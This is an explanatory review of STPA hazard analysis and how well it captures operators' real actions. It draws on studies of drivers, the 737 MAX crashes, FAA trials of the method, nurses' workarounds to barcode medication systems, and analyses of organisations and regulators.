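France's questions produced 22 scenarios in which a driver goes to a closed terminal. Most concern beliefs or information, as when a driver doesn't notice the signs or thinks the terminal is about to reopen. Phillips and colleagues then analyzed the same act using a different theory of cognition, which starts from what people want and what their surroundings allow them to do. This time they found drivers who go to the terminal to see for themselves, ring colleagues to find a workaround, stop for a meal or try to talk a manager into letting them in first.

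A list of control actions would omit most of these acts, and the analysts found them using a theory that relies on affordances, the idea Thornberry had used in 2014. France's questions do cover the operator's goals and alternative actions, so the same analysts might have found these acts the first time. Phillips and colleagues compared the approaches on only one unsafe control action, and had interviewed two people from port management but no drivers. They recorded the results as explanations of drivers' behavior and did not add the new acts to the table of unsafe control actions.

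### Two pairs of hands on the wheel

Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, object that the extension places the driver at the top of the control structure, above the automation. They accept that this suits a supervisor, perhaps in an industrial plant, but argue that a driver also shares the low-level work of controlling the car. With some lane-keeping systems, the driver and the computer apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. In some cars without a mechanical steering link, the computer combines the driver's input with its own.

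Monkhouse and Ward build their alternative on the model in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020), which also criticises STPA's control diagrams as complex. The model divides driving into three levels: planning the journey, carrying out manoeuvres such as negotiating a junction, and making individual steering and braking movements. Analysts can then ask what the person and the machine each contribute at each level. Monkhouse and colleagues tried the model on three driver assistance systems and concluded that it still needed an accompanying method, which Monkhouse and Ward supply.

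The extension's own examples partly answer this objection. In the Level 1 parking system, the computer steers while the driver brakes and accelerates, so the driver is already more than a supervisor. The driver's position at the top of an STPA diagram indicates authority, and the analyst can still draw an arrow straight from the driver to the vehicle. Thomas's aircraft diagram has such arrows from the pilots to the control surfaces. Another slide, a general diagram of what can go wrong in a control loop, includes conflicting control actions from two controllers. An analyst could therefore write that the driver steers left while the lane-keeping system is steering right.

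This works well when the driver and the computer have separate tasks, or when their commands clearly conflict. It is harder to apply when both push the wheel gently in the same direction and the car turns too far. Neither input is unsafe alone, so the analyst has to treat one as context for the other, and the inputs may change several times a second. The final step of the extension also fits this case poorly, because a driver holding a lane makes many small corrections without consciously choosing any of them. France's questions allow for skilled, automatic behaviour, but the analyst still has to start with a distinct action that somebody took or failed to take.

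## The 737 MAX trial and other tests of what analysts find about operators

The STPA accounts of Air France 447 and the Moscow landing were written after the crashes, by analysts who already knew which mistakes they had to explain. A fairer test would give analysts a system with flaws they don't know about, then compare their finished analysis with what happened in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a trial along these lines. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators (EASA and ANAC), ICAO and NASA learned STPA and tried it on real systems.

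Thomas co-wrote the STPA Handbook and teaches the method, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA, so this was not an outside audit.

### A trial with the incidents held back

The participants attended technical meetings and workshops and analysed real systems, both in groups and alone. Other teams had already taken the same systems through the usual development and safety assessment. After the participants submitted their results, the organisers revealed flaws and incidents discovered in service, which neither the participants nor the other teams had known about. The participants compared these with both sets of findings and answered surveys. More than 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the usual methods well.

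Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws in design, requirements, human interactions and operations that the earlier teams had overlooked. The organisers withheld the incidents from the participants, so hindsight can't explain this result. But Thomas and Van Houdt do not name the systems, list the flaws or give the number of participants who found each one. They also don't report how many of the withheld incidents the participants failed to anticipate.

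The comparison favours STPA in another way. An aircraft system enters service only after passing the usual assessment, so a serious design flaw found later is nearly always one that this assessment missed, and STPA could hardly do worse on it. A fairer test would include flaws that the usual methods caught, to see whether STPA also catches them.

Most of the other findings are the participants' judgements. All the participants reported that STPA offers a stronger way to identify and document critical assumptions about human factors, such as an assumption that a pilot will notice a warning. They also thought it would integrate human factors into the main safety assessment better than current practice does. One participant singled out asking why a controller would think an action was a good idea in that context. Another wanted to challenge methods that assign a number to human performance,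 arguing that the number ignores context.

These opinions deserve some weight because they come from people who review aircraft for a living. But people who have just put effort into learning a method may judge it generously, and a survey can't show how many assumptions they would have found without it.

Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge several limitations. Only about 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from the other agencies, and none spoke officially for their employers. Participants could skip questions. The exercises were small, and nobody applied STPA to a full certification project. They add that an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator and has limited success without one.

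### What the 737 MAX tests

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing had assumed that if MCAS did this wrongly, the crew would recognise the movement within seconds and treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which pilots already had a procedure. That procedure includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

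The assumption had some merit. The day before the first crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor and reached their destination. But the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' instruments disagree, and MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, whereas pilots would expect a runaway to be continuous. The crew in the first crash never switched off the motor. The crew in the second did, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand against the force of the air, and appear to have switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

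An STPA analyst could easily describe this. "Switch off electric trim" is an obvious control action for the crew, much like powering off the brake computer in the STPA Handbook. The crew can fail to switch it off when MCAS is wrongly pushing the nose down, or switch it off too late to recover by hand. "Switch on electric trim" is also a control action, and it is unsafe while the fault remains.

STPA's main advantage here comes from its worst-case rule. Analysts who assume the crew will respond promptly can rate the fault as less serious, and the designers may then see little need to prevent it. In STPA, the unsafe control action stays in the table however capable the pilots are, and the analyst has to explain how it could happen. Doing that properly would probably mean asking what else the crew would be seeing and hearing at the time.

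In the FAA trial's survey, more than two-thirds of the participants who answered the question believed that STPA would catch the 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice. The organisers put the question to everyone, including participants who had missed part of the discussions of the accidents, which ran longer than planned. Every other question in the survey also had more than two-thirds agreement among those who answered.

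People answering this question knew the outcome and had to imagine an analysis that nobody had carried out, unlike the analysts in the exercises with withheld incidents. Thomas and Van Houdt also say that regulators and industry groups used STPA to identify the aircraft's vulnerabilities, in some cases before receiving the accident investigators' findings, but they give no details of those analyses. Even without those findings, an analyst working after the first crash might well have known to look at the stabiliser.

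Even if the participants are right, we can learn little from the 737 MAX about actions missing from the list, because Boeing's mistake was to expect crews to take a known action at the right time while they were dealing with several alarms at once.

### How far analysts agree

If STPA finds what operators do, different analysts should find roughly the same things, and so should one analyst on different days. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) tested STPA and two other methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, by measuring how closely analysts' results matched their own earlier results and a reference analysis.

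The team used signal detection theory, which sorts each possible answer into one of four groups. A hit (H) is a risk that appears in both analyses, and a miss (M) appears only in the reference. A false alarm (F) appears only in the analyst's version, and a correct rejection (C) appears in neither. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), a companion study by the same team, combines the four into a single score, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

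(H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The team calls 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong. Suppose there are 100 possible risks. The reference lists 20 of them and an analyst lists 20, with 10 on both lists. The analyst then has 10 hits, 10 misses, 10 false alarms and 70 correct rejections, for a score of 0.375.

Hulme and colleagues found weak to moderate reliability and validity for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them. STPA identified the most risks.

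The companion study tested STAMP-CAST, a method for analysing accidents that rests on the same accident model as STPA. Thirty analysts examined a fatal collision between an automated Uber car and a pedestrian, and repeated the work four weeks later. They matched 17 contributory factors to parts of a control structure, then classified each as a kind of control or feedback failure. When each analyst's second answers were compared with their first, the average hit rates were 66% for matching and 43% for classifying. When ten of the more experienced analysts were compared with one another, the median hit rates were 61% and 56%. All four figures were below the team's 80% threshold for acceptable agreement, but agreement between analysts was higher with STAMP-CAST than with the two other accident methods.

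These analysts were mostly new to the method and had an hour for each analysis, after 30 minutes of practice. By contrast, *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026), a set of slides on running STPA projects, recommends a course of two to five days, then a first project with a facilitator. STPA teams also pool their ideas. A study of Net-HARMS, *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, found that individuals performed poorly but validity improved significantly when the researchers combined their analyses.

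Thomas and Van Houdt describe a more encouraging result, in which practitioners with standard STPA training consistently found the flaws in an aircraft engine's control system. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hulme and colleagues. Twenty analysts could all find the same serious flaw and still produce lists that overlap only moderately, because a full analysis contains hundreds of smaller entries that they might differ on.

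Tests of agreement are close to useless, though, for showing whether analysts can find operator actions that aren't already listed. The Uber analysts were given the factors and the control structure, so they had no opportunity to add an action. Comparing results with a reference analysis can even penalise originality, because a real workaround that the reference lacked would count as a false alarm.

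### The pilot of an air taxi

Recent aviation analyses still use short, broad lists for pilots. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies electric air taxis that take off and land vertically (eVTOLs). The UK Department for Transport funded the work. The analysts imagined flights from London Heliport to Silverstone with four to six passengers and one pilot, whom they call the Commander. They drew five control structures, covering stages from regulatory preparation to landing, and treated the aircraft as a black box.

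One of the Commander's actions is "Aircraft Control", which is unsafe if, for example, the Commander provides it too late when the aircraft is about to hit a building or a drone. Another is "SafetyInstructions", which is unsafe if the Commander does not tell passengers where the emergency exits are and they later have to get out quickly. Like "treatment" for a doctor, "Aircraft Control" is so broad that the list omits very little, but it doesn't prompt an analyst to consider any particular manoeuvre.

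The broad label suits the study's purpose, which was to find gaps in regulations and procedures. The analysts identified 317 unsafe control actions across all the controllers and took the 110 highest-priority ones through to the fourth step, which produced 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking the rest, they had 124 high-priority requirements. Existing rules and procedures did not cover 56 of these. The breakdown by stakeholder assigns requirements to the regulator, vertiports, aircraft operators and air traffic control, but none directly to the Commander.

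The ranking also pushes pilots down the list. In *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) give each unsafe control action a severity score from 1 to 20 and multiply it by an impact score for the controller, which is 6 for the regulator and 1 for the Commander. A Commander's error that kills everyone on board therefore scores 20, while a regulator's error that causes the partial loss of a mission scores 24. They defend this by pointing out that a regulator's mistake can affect many operators and aircraft at once. Expert ratings make up the other half of the ranking, so a pilot's error can still rank high.

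Those ratings varied considerably between individuals. To allow for this, the team re-ranked the list 1,000 times, changing each rating at random by up to 10%. But the experts rated most factors from 1 to 3, so a one-point difference between two experts was much larger than any change the simulation made. Elizebeth and colleagues acknowledge that STPA depends heavily on the analyst, and that for some reviews one person represented an entire stakeholder.

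The study does handle one awkward kind of human behaviour well. An aircraft operator has to release each aircraft for service, so the study lists "Aircraft Release To Service" as a control action, and the analysts record that it is unsafe when nobody has made adequate checks. This is much like the clinician's false sign-off, but here the sign-off is a listed control action, so analysts can identify its misuse in the third step. They suggest causes including overloaded staff and a process that has degraded over time.

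### Unanticipated actions

The closest thing to evidence on unlisted acts is in an appendix to the FAA evaluation, which summarises 60 uses of STPA in aviation. In 2014 Rolls-Royce applied the method to an engine control system that had already passed the standard assessments and two years of flight testing. The analysts found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour. Later, both engines shut down unexpectedly in two incidents on other aircraft, whose similar systems had been developed without STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt say that both events involved "unanticipated pilot actions" and other factors that the STPA analysis had predicted years earlier.

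In another entry, separate teams of professionals analysed a cooling system using STPA or one of two older methods, without knowing about its past incidents. Only the STPA team found the critical flaws behind those incidents, including unanticipated human behaviour.

This is better evidence than a survey, because the predictions came before the engine shutdowns and the cooling teams did not know the answers. However, both accounts rely at least partly on Thomas's own conference talks, and neither describes what the people did. A pilot's action can be "unanticipated" even if it is on the analysts' list, because the designers never expected an ordinary control to move at that moment, as with the reverser lever in Moscow.

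None of these studies measured how many of an operator's real acts fell outside the analysts' list. To measure this, researchers would need an independent record of what people do at work, such as the workarounds that hospital researchers have documented among nurses, and an STPA analysis by a team that had not seen that record. They could then count the acts that matched a control action, appeared only in the loss scenarios, or were missed by the team.

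## Nurses, doctors and medication systems

Hospitals are a good place to make this comparison because researchers have observed and recorded how nurses depart from procedure, and STPA analysts have studied some of the same work. The most useful record concerns barcode systems for giving patients their drugs. The researchers who compiled it were not using STPA, so they had no reason to favour behaviour that suits the method.

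### Opioid prescribing and hospital medication

A team of systems engineers, clinicians and healthcare researchers used STPA to design a safer process for prescribing opioids at an urban primary care clinic. They identified 2 losses, 10 hazards and 49 unsafe control actions, and suggested 16 improvements involving technology and people. The suggestions were direct and specific, but stakeholders thought some would be hard to carry out without strong support from senior managers.

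Forty-nine unsafe control actions is a small number for a whole clinic. The STPA Handbook lists 24 for the flight crew's control of the wheel brakes alone, so the team probably described the clinic's work in fairly broad terms. Even so, the clinic's providers generally found the method somewhat overwhelming, because it took a lot of time, produced a lot of information and departed from the simpler idea of one cause leading to one effect. In practice, this limits how fully analysts can list what people really do, since every shortcut they add makes more work and they need the same busy staff to help with it.

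Baker's 2022 thesis, *Safety in Hospital Medication Administration Applying STAMP Processes*, is about the stage at which hospital staff give patients their drugs. Baker argues that hospitals have repeatedly used root cause analysis, which traces an accident back to its underlying causes, without making this stage much safer. Baker applies the accident-analysis method CAST to a common medication error, then applies STPA to medication administration as a whole and looks for gaps in how hospitals manage safety.

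Using the two methods together could help analysts account for workarounds. An analyst who investigates a real error starts with what the nurse did, whether or not anyone had listed it, and can then add it to the hazard analysis as a control action or a cause. But this only works for workarounds that contributed to an investigated error, so it would miss a nurse who skips a scan and still gives the right drug.

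Neither study's summary mentions workarounds. The analysis of clinical software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) covers them in much more detail.

### Workarounds in the Veterans Affairs analysis

In the appendix to their report, Thomas and colleagues give clinicians five control actions: providing treatment, providing a diagnostic test, entering patient data, ordering treatment from a provider inside the organisation, and ordering it from one outside. They identify 26 ways these actions can be unsafe, 11 of them for providing treatment. Workarounds appear in several parts of the analysis.

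One, listed in the table of unsafe control actions, is that a clinician enters patient data in a form that cannot trigger the necessary alerts. For example, a patient mentions a drug that another doctor prescribed, and the clinician types it into a free-text note. The software does not check the note for drug interactions, so no alert appears when someone later prescribes a drug that reacts badly with the first.

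Thomas and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation in their loss scenarios. The clinician may mistakenly overestimate the software's ability to search free text, or may use a workaround because the proper steps, known from training, seem to take too long. Both lead to the same entry in the table, so the analysts did not have to distinguish them until the fourth step. The same ambiguity arose in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, where the reviewers had to look at the cause of some behaviours before they could say whether they were workarounds. They counted failing to check a patient's identity band as a workaround when the reason was the time it took.

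The table includes the free-text entry because the analysts interpreted context broadly. In most unsafe control actions, the context is a fact about the situation, such as the patient's allergy, but here it is how the clinician carries out the action. Interpreting context this way lets an analyst include many improper ways of doing a listed task.

Other workarounds appear only as causes. Clinicians see so many alerts that they may get into the habit of dismissing them to finish their work in a reasonable time. According to the report, the VA has about 70% more alert rules than civilian systems, and clinicians override about 90% of alerts, though the 90% figure is inflated because it includes purely informational alerts whose only button is "OK". Dismissing an alert must be one of the most common things a clinician does with this software, but it is not one of the five control actions. It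 appears only as a reason why a clinician might give a treatment that interacts badly with the patient's condition. The false sign-off also appears in the scenarios as a cause.

There is a case for handling alerts this way. Thomas and colleagues list the problem among the software's unsafe control actions, one of which is generating a clinically irrelevant alert, and this gives engineers something to fix. An entry saying that the clinician must not dismiss important alerts would invite another round of training, whereas they want to change the system and avoid blaming individuals.

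Workarounds can also hide problems from the people who could solve them. The VA's health IT team, which maintains the alert rules, learns about broken rules mainly from tickets that clinicians submit voluntarily. Three or four people look after about 4,000 rules. In one loss scenario, the team does not fix a broken rule because nobody has reported it. The scenario does not cover why, but workarounds are a likely explanation. A clinician who has found a way past the faulty screen can treat the patient and has little reason to report the problem.

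The health IT team also uses workarounds. The software vendor's ready-made rules often do not meet the VA's standards, so the team writes extra ones. The vendor's next update may break these extra rules. This workaround fits easily into the table because "fix rule" is one of the team's control actions, and one way it can be unsafe is by having unintended consequences.

*Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) includes a table of unsafe control actions specifically for human operators, in this case the health IT team. The table covers two control actions, creating an alert and updating its logic, both part of the team's assigned work. In one entry, the team sets up a lab test alert "too late after a system downtime". Kim then suggests why the team might not update an alert after a drug's identification code changes. They may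 think another group has already done it, have orders to freeze all changes, or take the absence of alerts as a sign that the rule is working.

### Fifteen ways around a barcode scanner

A barcode medication system is meant to ensure that the right patient gets the right drug, in the right dose, by the right route and at the right time. The nurse scans a staff badge, collects the drugs and checks their labels against the electronic medication record. The nurse then scans the drug and the patient's wristband, gives the drug and records it. If the patient, drug and order do not match, the software alerts the nurse, who can either correct the problem or override the alert and give a reason.

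Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied how nurses used barcode medication systems in practice at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and a 929-bed group of four hospitals on the East Coast (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008). They made 62 structured observations, shadowed nurses on their rounds, and interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists, managers and IT staff. They also attended hospital meetings, took part in one hospital's hazard analysis, and examined a month of override records from the East Coast hospitals. They included a workaround only if someone had observed, reported or documented it.

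Koppel and colleagues found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff omit a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they do steps out of order, recording a drug before the patient has taken it. The other seven involve what they call unauthorised steps. Nurses printed extra copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them on doorjambs, supply cupboards and the scanner itself, or wore several on their sleeves. Some muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

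Of the 31 causes Koppel and colleagues identified for these workarounds, 11 concern the technology, 3 the task, 12 the organisation, 2 the patient and 3 the physical surroundings. Patients chew or soak their wristbands. Computer carts do not fit through doorways. Some drug barcodes are unreadable because they are covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. The causes and workarounds do not match one to one, and failing to scan a drug has 19 possible causes. None of the workarounds was malicious, and Koppel and colleagues say they may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous for the patient.

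Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications they recorded and for 4.2% of patients. Koppel and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure how common workarounds are. In roughly three-quarters of the medication overrides, the nurse explained only that something would not scan. The override records provided evidence for just 3 of the 15 workarounds. When a nurse scans a copy of the patient's barcode, the software receives what looks like a normal scan, so there is no alert to override. The systems do prevent errors, though. Over a year, nurses at the East Coast hospitals apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts.

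The list of 15 is certainly incomplete, as Koppel and colleagues say. The nurses knew that researchers were watching, which would have encouraged them to follow the rules. The researchers also would not have counted any workarounds that had become accepted practice. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* reduced the effect of being watched by using disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2016. Other hospital software probably has at least as many workarounds. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites an investigation that described 42 types in the computer systems doctors use to order drugs.

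Nurses still have reasons to work around barcode systems. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, describes drugs and wristbands without working barcodes, frequent interruptions, and technology that does not fit the way staff work.

### Sorting the workarounds

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* applies STPA to a robot that helps people dress. It says the range of possible human actions is "finite but could be numerous", so the analysts used a task scenario to choose the essential ones. An analyst who did the same for a nurse giving a drug might list four control actions: scan the patient, scan the drug, administer the drug and record it.

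The table below sorts Koppel and colleagues' 15 workarounds by whether an STPA analyst could identify them from those four actions. The sorting is this reference's own, not a published result. A workaround counts as caught if the analyst could describe it as one of the four actions being left out, or being done in the wrong circumstances, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. The description can mention the patient, the drug and the order, but not any act other than those four.

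An entry does not count if it covers only the eventual harm. For example, several of these workarounds could end with "The nurse administers a drug meant for another patient", but an analyst would not learn from that entry that any of them exists.

| Workaround | Matching unsafe control action | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| **Omitted steps** | | |
| 1. Scans the drug without looking at the label and medication list | None | No |
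| 2. Physician does not review the medication record | None | No |
| 3. Gives the drug without reading the instructions for giving it | None | No |
| 4. Skips a second person's check, or the second nurse confirms without looking | None | No |
| 5. Does not check for new orders | None | No |
| 6. Does not scan the patient | Scan patient: not given | Yes |
| 7. Does not scan the drug | Scan drug: not given | Yes |
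| **Steps out of sequence** | | |
| 8. Records the drug before the patient has taken it | Record: too early | Yes |
| **Unauthorised steps** | | |
| 9. Scans a copy of the patient's barcode | Scan patient: not given | Partly |
| 10. Prepares and scans several patients' drugs together | Scan drug: too early | Yes |
| 11. Scans the label after removing it from the drug | Scan drug: too late | Yes |
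| 12. Scans one package several times in place of the others | Scan drug: not given for the others | Yes |
| 13. Takes the scanner where the cart's alarm is out of sight | None | No |
| 14. Gives part of a dose but records all of it | Record: given when the patient received less | Yes |
| 15. Mutes the alarms | None | No |

The four actions cover seven workarounds, partly cover one and miss seven. This count is generous, because matching a known workaround to an entry is much easier than thinking of it unprompted. An analyst who wrote "too late" beside "scan drug" would probably imagine a nurse who forgot to scan until afterwards, not the nurses Koppel and colleagues describe, who unwrapped all the drugs, stuck the labels on their sleeves and scanned them in one go.

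Surprisingly, the list misses most of the workarounds that omit a step. Only two of the seven fit STPA's column for actions that the controller does not give, though that column should make omissions the easiest workarounds to catch. The column works only for steps that are on the list, and the other five are failures to look at something or to have someone else look. An analyst might leave these off even a longer list, because under the STPA Handbook's conventions, reading a label is a way of getting feedback and not a control action. A nurse's failure to read the label would then appear in STPA's fourth step, as a reason for giving the wrong drug.

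A higher share of the unauthorised steps is caught, four of the seven. Koppel and colleagues use the term for changes in how staff carry out a step as well as for new steps, and most of these are odd ways of scanning or recording. For example, a nurse with a syringe containing 10 mg of morphine correctly gives the 4 mg ordered, but lets the software record 10 mg because correcting it takes extra steps. "Record" is on the list, so an analyst can find this case just by asking when a record would be wrong.

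The copied barcode is harder to classify. It fits the table's entry for not scanning the patient, and Koppel and colleagues also discuss copied barcodes as a way of omitting a step, although their own table lists them as unauthorised. But scanning a copy is worse than not scanning at all. If the nurse skips the scan, the software detects the missing confirmation and prompts for a reason. If the nurse scans a copy from the wrong doorjamb, the software receives a false confirmation and issues no alert. A designer who knew only about the skipped scan might make scanning compulsory, which would give nurses another reason to keep copies.

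A longer list of actions would catch more workarounds. The system requires checking the drug against the medication record, and adding that check as a fifth action would catch workarounds 1, 3 and 5. The analyst could also add a second nurse's confirmation of high-risk drugs and physicians' review of the record. That would bring the total to 12, and the list would then cover all the omitted steps.

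With a coarser list of control actions, the count depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose the nurse's only control action is "give medication", much like the broad "treatment" that some analysts use for doctors. Under the rule above, the count falls to zero because scanning and recording are no longer on the list. If the analyst can mention any act in the context, the count rises to 15, since "The nurse gives medication when the alarm is muted" is a valid entry. But an analyst could write that entry only after thinking of the muted alarm, and the words "give medication" do little to suggest it. One of Thomas and colleagues' entries for clinicians, providing treatment before completing a required earlier step, is a useful compromise. It would prompt an analyst to ask about each required step, which would help with the omitted checks but not with the alarm.

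Even the longer list omits the muted alarm and the scanner that nurses carry out of sight of its cart, and it covers only half of the problem with the copied barcode. In all three cases, the nurse changes the information that the software or the nurse receives. The copied barcode gives the software false information about who is in front of the scanner, and in the other two cases a warning does not reach the nurse.

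STPA's fourth step is a better place to look for these, because that is where analysts ask how information could be missing or wrong. Starting from "The nurse administers the drug when the software has detected a mismatch", an analyst would ask why the nurse might not know about the mismatch. A broken speaker is an obvious answer. An analyst who knows what a ward is like at night is more likely to think of a nurse who mutes the alarm so that patients can sleep.

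The Midwestern hospital's own hazard analysis gives some idea of how useful that knowledge is. The hospital used failure mode and effects analysis, an older method in which a team maps the steps of a process and asks how each could fail. The team included six nurses who used the barcode system, along with pharmacists, physicians and engineers. They found 202 ways for the process to fail, 92 of them related to the barcode system. Koppel and colleagues cite this analysis as a source for 13 of the 15 workarounds, including the copied barcodes and the muted alarms.

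Nurses were already using the system and could describe what happened on the wards, so the team was not predicting these workarounds from a design. The result still suggests that the choice of participants can matter as much as the choice of method. Koppel and colleagues cite the hazard analysis for all but two of the workarounds. They learned from interviews and observation that nurses were scanning labels they had removed from the drugs, and from observation alone that nurses were taking the scanner away from its cart.

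## Managers and regulators described by responsibilities

A nurse giving a drug follows a known series of steps, so an analyst can list them and compare the list with what happens on the ward. The hospital managers above the nurse have no such series of steps. They can hire or refuse to hire staff, buy a cheaper scanner, praise one ward in front of another or leave a complaint unanswered, and any of these may change how nurses work months later.

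The effects are also hard to follow. Harrington retells a case in which an insurer thought a hospital had too many adverse events and stopped paying for the extra care patients needed after them. To make up for the lost income, the hospital took in more patients without adding staff or equipment, and its rate of adverse events went up. "Set payment policy" is an easy control action to list for an insurer, but the harm came from how the hospital's managers responded.

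Analysts have mostly described managers and regulators by their responsibilities, listing control actions only in places. In the wheel-braking example, responsibilities were a step towards a list of the crew's actions, but an analysis of managers may never produce such a list.

### Stringfellow's guidewords

The fullest early attempt is Stringfellow's MIT thesis, *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (2010), which Leveson supervised. Stringfellow first drew up a taxonomy of human and organisational errors, such as wrongly prioritised goals. The taxonomy worked for explaining past accidents but was of limited use for an organisation that had not yet had one, because knowing that managers sometimes get their priorities wrong doesn't tell an engineer where to look.

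Stringfellow therefore read accident reports from aviation, energy, manufacturing and medicine, and marked each "inadequate control action" (roughly what STPA now calls an unsafe control action) and the circumstances that explained, permitted or encouraged it. Stringfellow then grouped these circumstances until no new groups appeared, which produced nine guidewords.

| Guideword | What the analyst looks into |
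|---|---|
| History | Past experience, education, cultural norms, habits |
| Pressures | Deadlines, production targets, incentives, politics |
| Resources | Staff, money, time |
| Safety culture | Values, incident reporting, workarounds, safety management |
| Tools and interface | Risk assessments, checklists, displays |
| Communication | Language, procedures, data, who needs to know what |
| Training | Formal and informal training for the job |
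| Human cognition | Tolerance of risk, whether the task suits a person |
| Human physiology | Lack of sleep, intoxication |

An analyst first finds the inadequate control actions by comparing each controller's responsibilities with what the controller did or might do. The analyst then considers what the controller needs to act safely, such as the right goals or an accurate mental model, and uses the guidewords to ask how each could go wrong. For goals and pressures, the analyst lists the pressures on a manager, works out how they change over time, and asks whether they could make safety a lower priority than another goal. If they could, the organisation needs to be redesigned.

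Analysts use the guidewords to explain the actions already listed, not to find more. Stringfellow contrasts them with the guidewords of Human HAZOP, an older method in which analysts start from a description of a task and use phrases such as "no action" and "less action" to find departures from it. Human HAZOP relies on the team's expertise to identify causes. Stringfellow's method gives analysts more help with causes, but they have to identify the actions from the responsibilities.

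### The FAA and a border drone

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B drone crashed within 100 yards of a house in Nogales, Arizona, without hurting anyone. Pilots from its manufacturer, General Atomics, were flying it on a surveillance flight for the US border agency. One pilot's console froze, and the pilot switched control to a second console without following the checklist. The control stick there was in a position that cut off the fuel. The engine starved, and the drone descended until it lost contact with its ground station, then flew on uncontrolled until it crashed.

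Stringfellow continues the analysis past the checklist and up the control structure to the FAA. The FAA had given the border agency a waiver to fly the drone in the national airspace, although the drone did not meet the usual safety standards.

The FAA's responsibilities included making sure that air traffic controllers could keep other aircraft clear of the drone, and that the drone itself could fly safely. For the second of these, it needed evidence of a capable operator and adequate maintenance. Comparing these responsibilities with events gives two inadequate control actions:

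- The FAA issued the waiver, which let the border agency certify the drone itself and fly it in areas beyond line-of-sight contact.
- The FAA did not ensure that air traffic control understood the drone's operations well enough.

Stringfellow then goes through the guidewords. The agency had already flown the route several times without an accident, which may have made the operation look safe (history). The FAA felt pushed to approve a national security mission quickly (pressures). It lacked the in-house expertise to assess the drone (resources), and its application process did not include a risk assessment (tools). The missions were classified, and nobody had told the FAA about earlier problems with the aircraft (communication). Some of this is conjecture, because the accident report Stringfellow worked from contained little about the FAA's internal workings.

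The first inadequate control action would fit easily into an STPA table. In Stringfellow's control structure, the FAA can approve an application, reject it or work with the applicant to change it, so an analyst could write "The FAA approves the application when the applicant has not shown that the aircraft is safe."

The second responsibility fits less well. The nearest action in the control structure is delivering information about drone missions to air traffic control, and the FAA could have delivered every flight plan and still left controllers unprepared for a drone that had lost contact. The responsibility covers this failure. It would also cover poor training or the lack of an emergency telephone number, without an analyst having to list either beforehand. But it gives a reviewer little help in deciding whether the FAA has now done enough, because nothing defines how much understanding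 is sufficient.

Stringfellow acknowledges that an organisation may use too many controls to fit on one diagram, and suggests drawing separate diagrams for policy, hiring and funding. The analyst should then check whether each control is strong and has feedback that arrives soon enough. A weak control may be worse than none because people trust it. The waiver process looks like an example, since it required an application and approval but very little evidence of safety.

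Stringfellow's thesis says that nobody can prove the method complete, but Stringfellow is highly confident that it can find all the inadequate control actions, because analysts derive them from responsibilities and safety constraints. However, somebody has to list the responsibilities too, and could miss some. For Nogales, Stringfellow took them from the accident report, written by investigators who already knew what had gone wrong. An analyst working before the crash might not have listed the FAA's responsibility to make sure air traffic control understands drones.

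### An engineering company in the STPA Handbook

Leveson and Thomas devote a chapter of the STPA Handbook to organisations. Their example is a company that wants to deliver complex products on time, within budget and to its customers' satisfaction. They chose it to show that STPA can deal with goals other than safety. The details are generic because their findings from real companies are confidential.

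The analysts begin by interviewing managers, engineers and, if possible, customers about what goes wrong. They turn the answers into principles for the company's culture, and the principles into requirements. They model who controls whom only after writing the requirements, and then look for the people who are supposed to meet each one.

A project manager in this model has eight responsibilities, including "technical decision making", "milestone and schedule management" and "team dynamics/communication". These are much broader than "power off the brake computer", and they leave open what the manager may do to fulfil them.

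Much of the analysis consists of tracing requirements to responsibilities. For example, one requirement is that technical decisions must not depend on business strategy when the schedule conflicts with quality. The analysts trace it to project and programme management, and find that technical decisions there depend on both business strategy and the project manager. The remedy is to set up a separate technical authority. Other faults are visible from the diagram alone, such as a manager who directs a group but gets no feedback from it. In the chapter's sample diagram, four units at the same level are assumed to coordinate their projects, though nobody is responsible for making sure they do.

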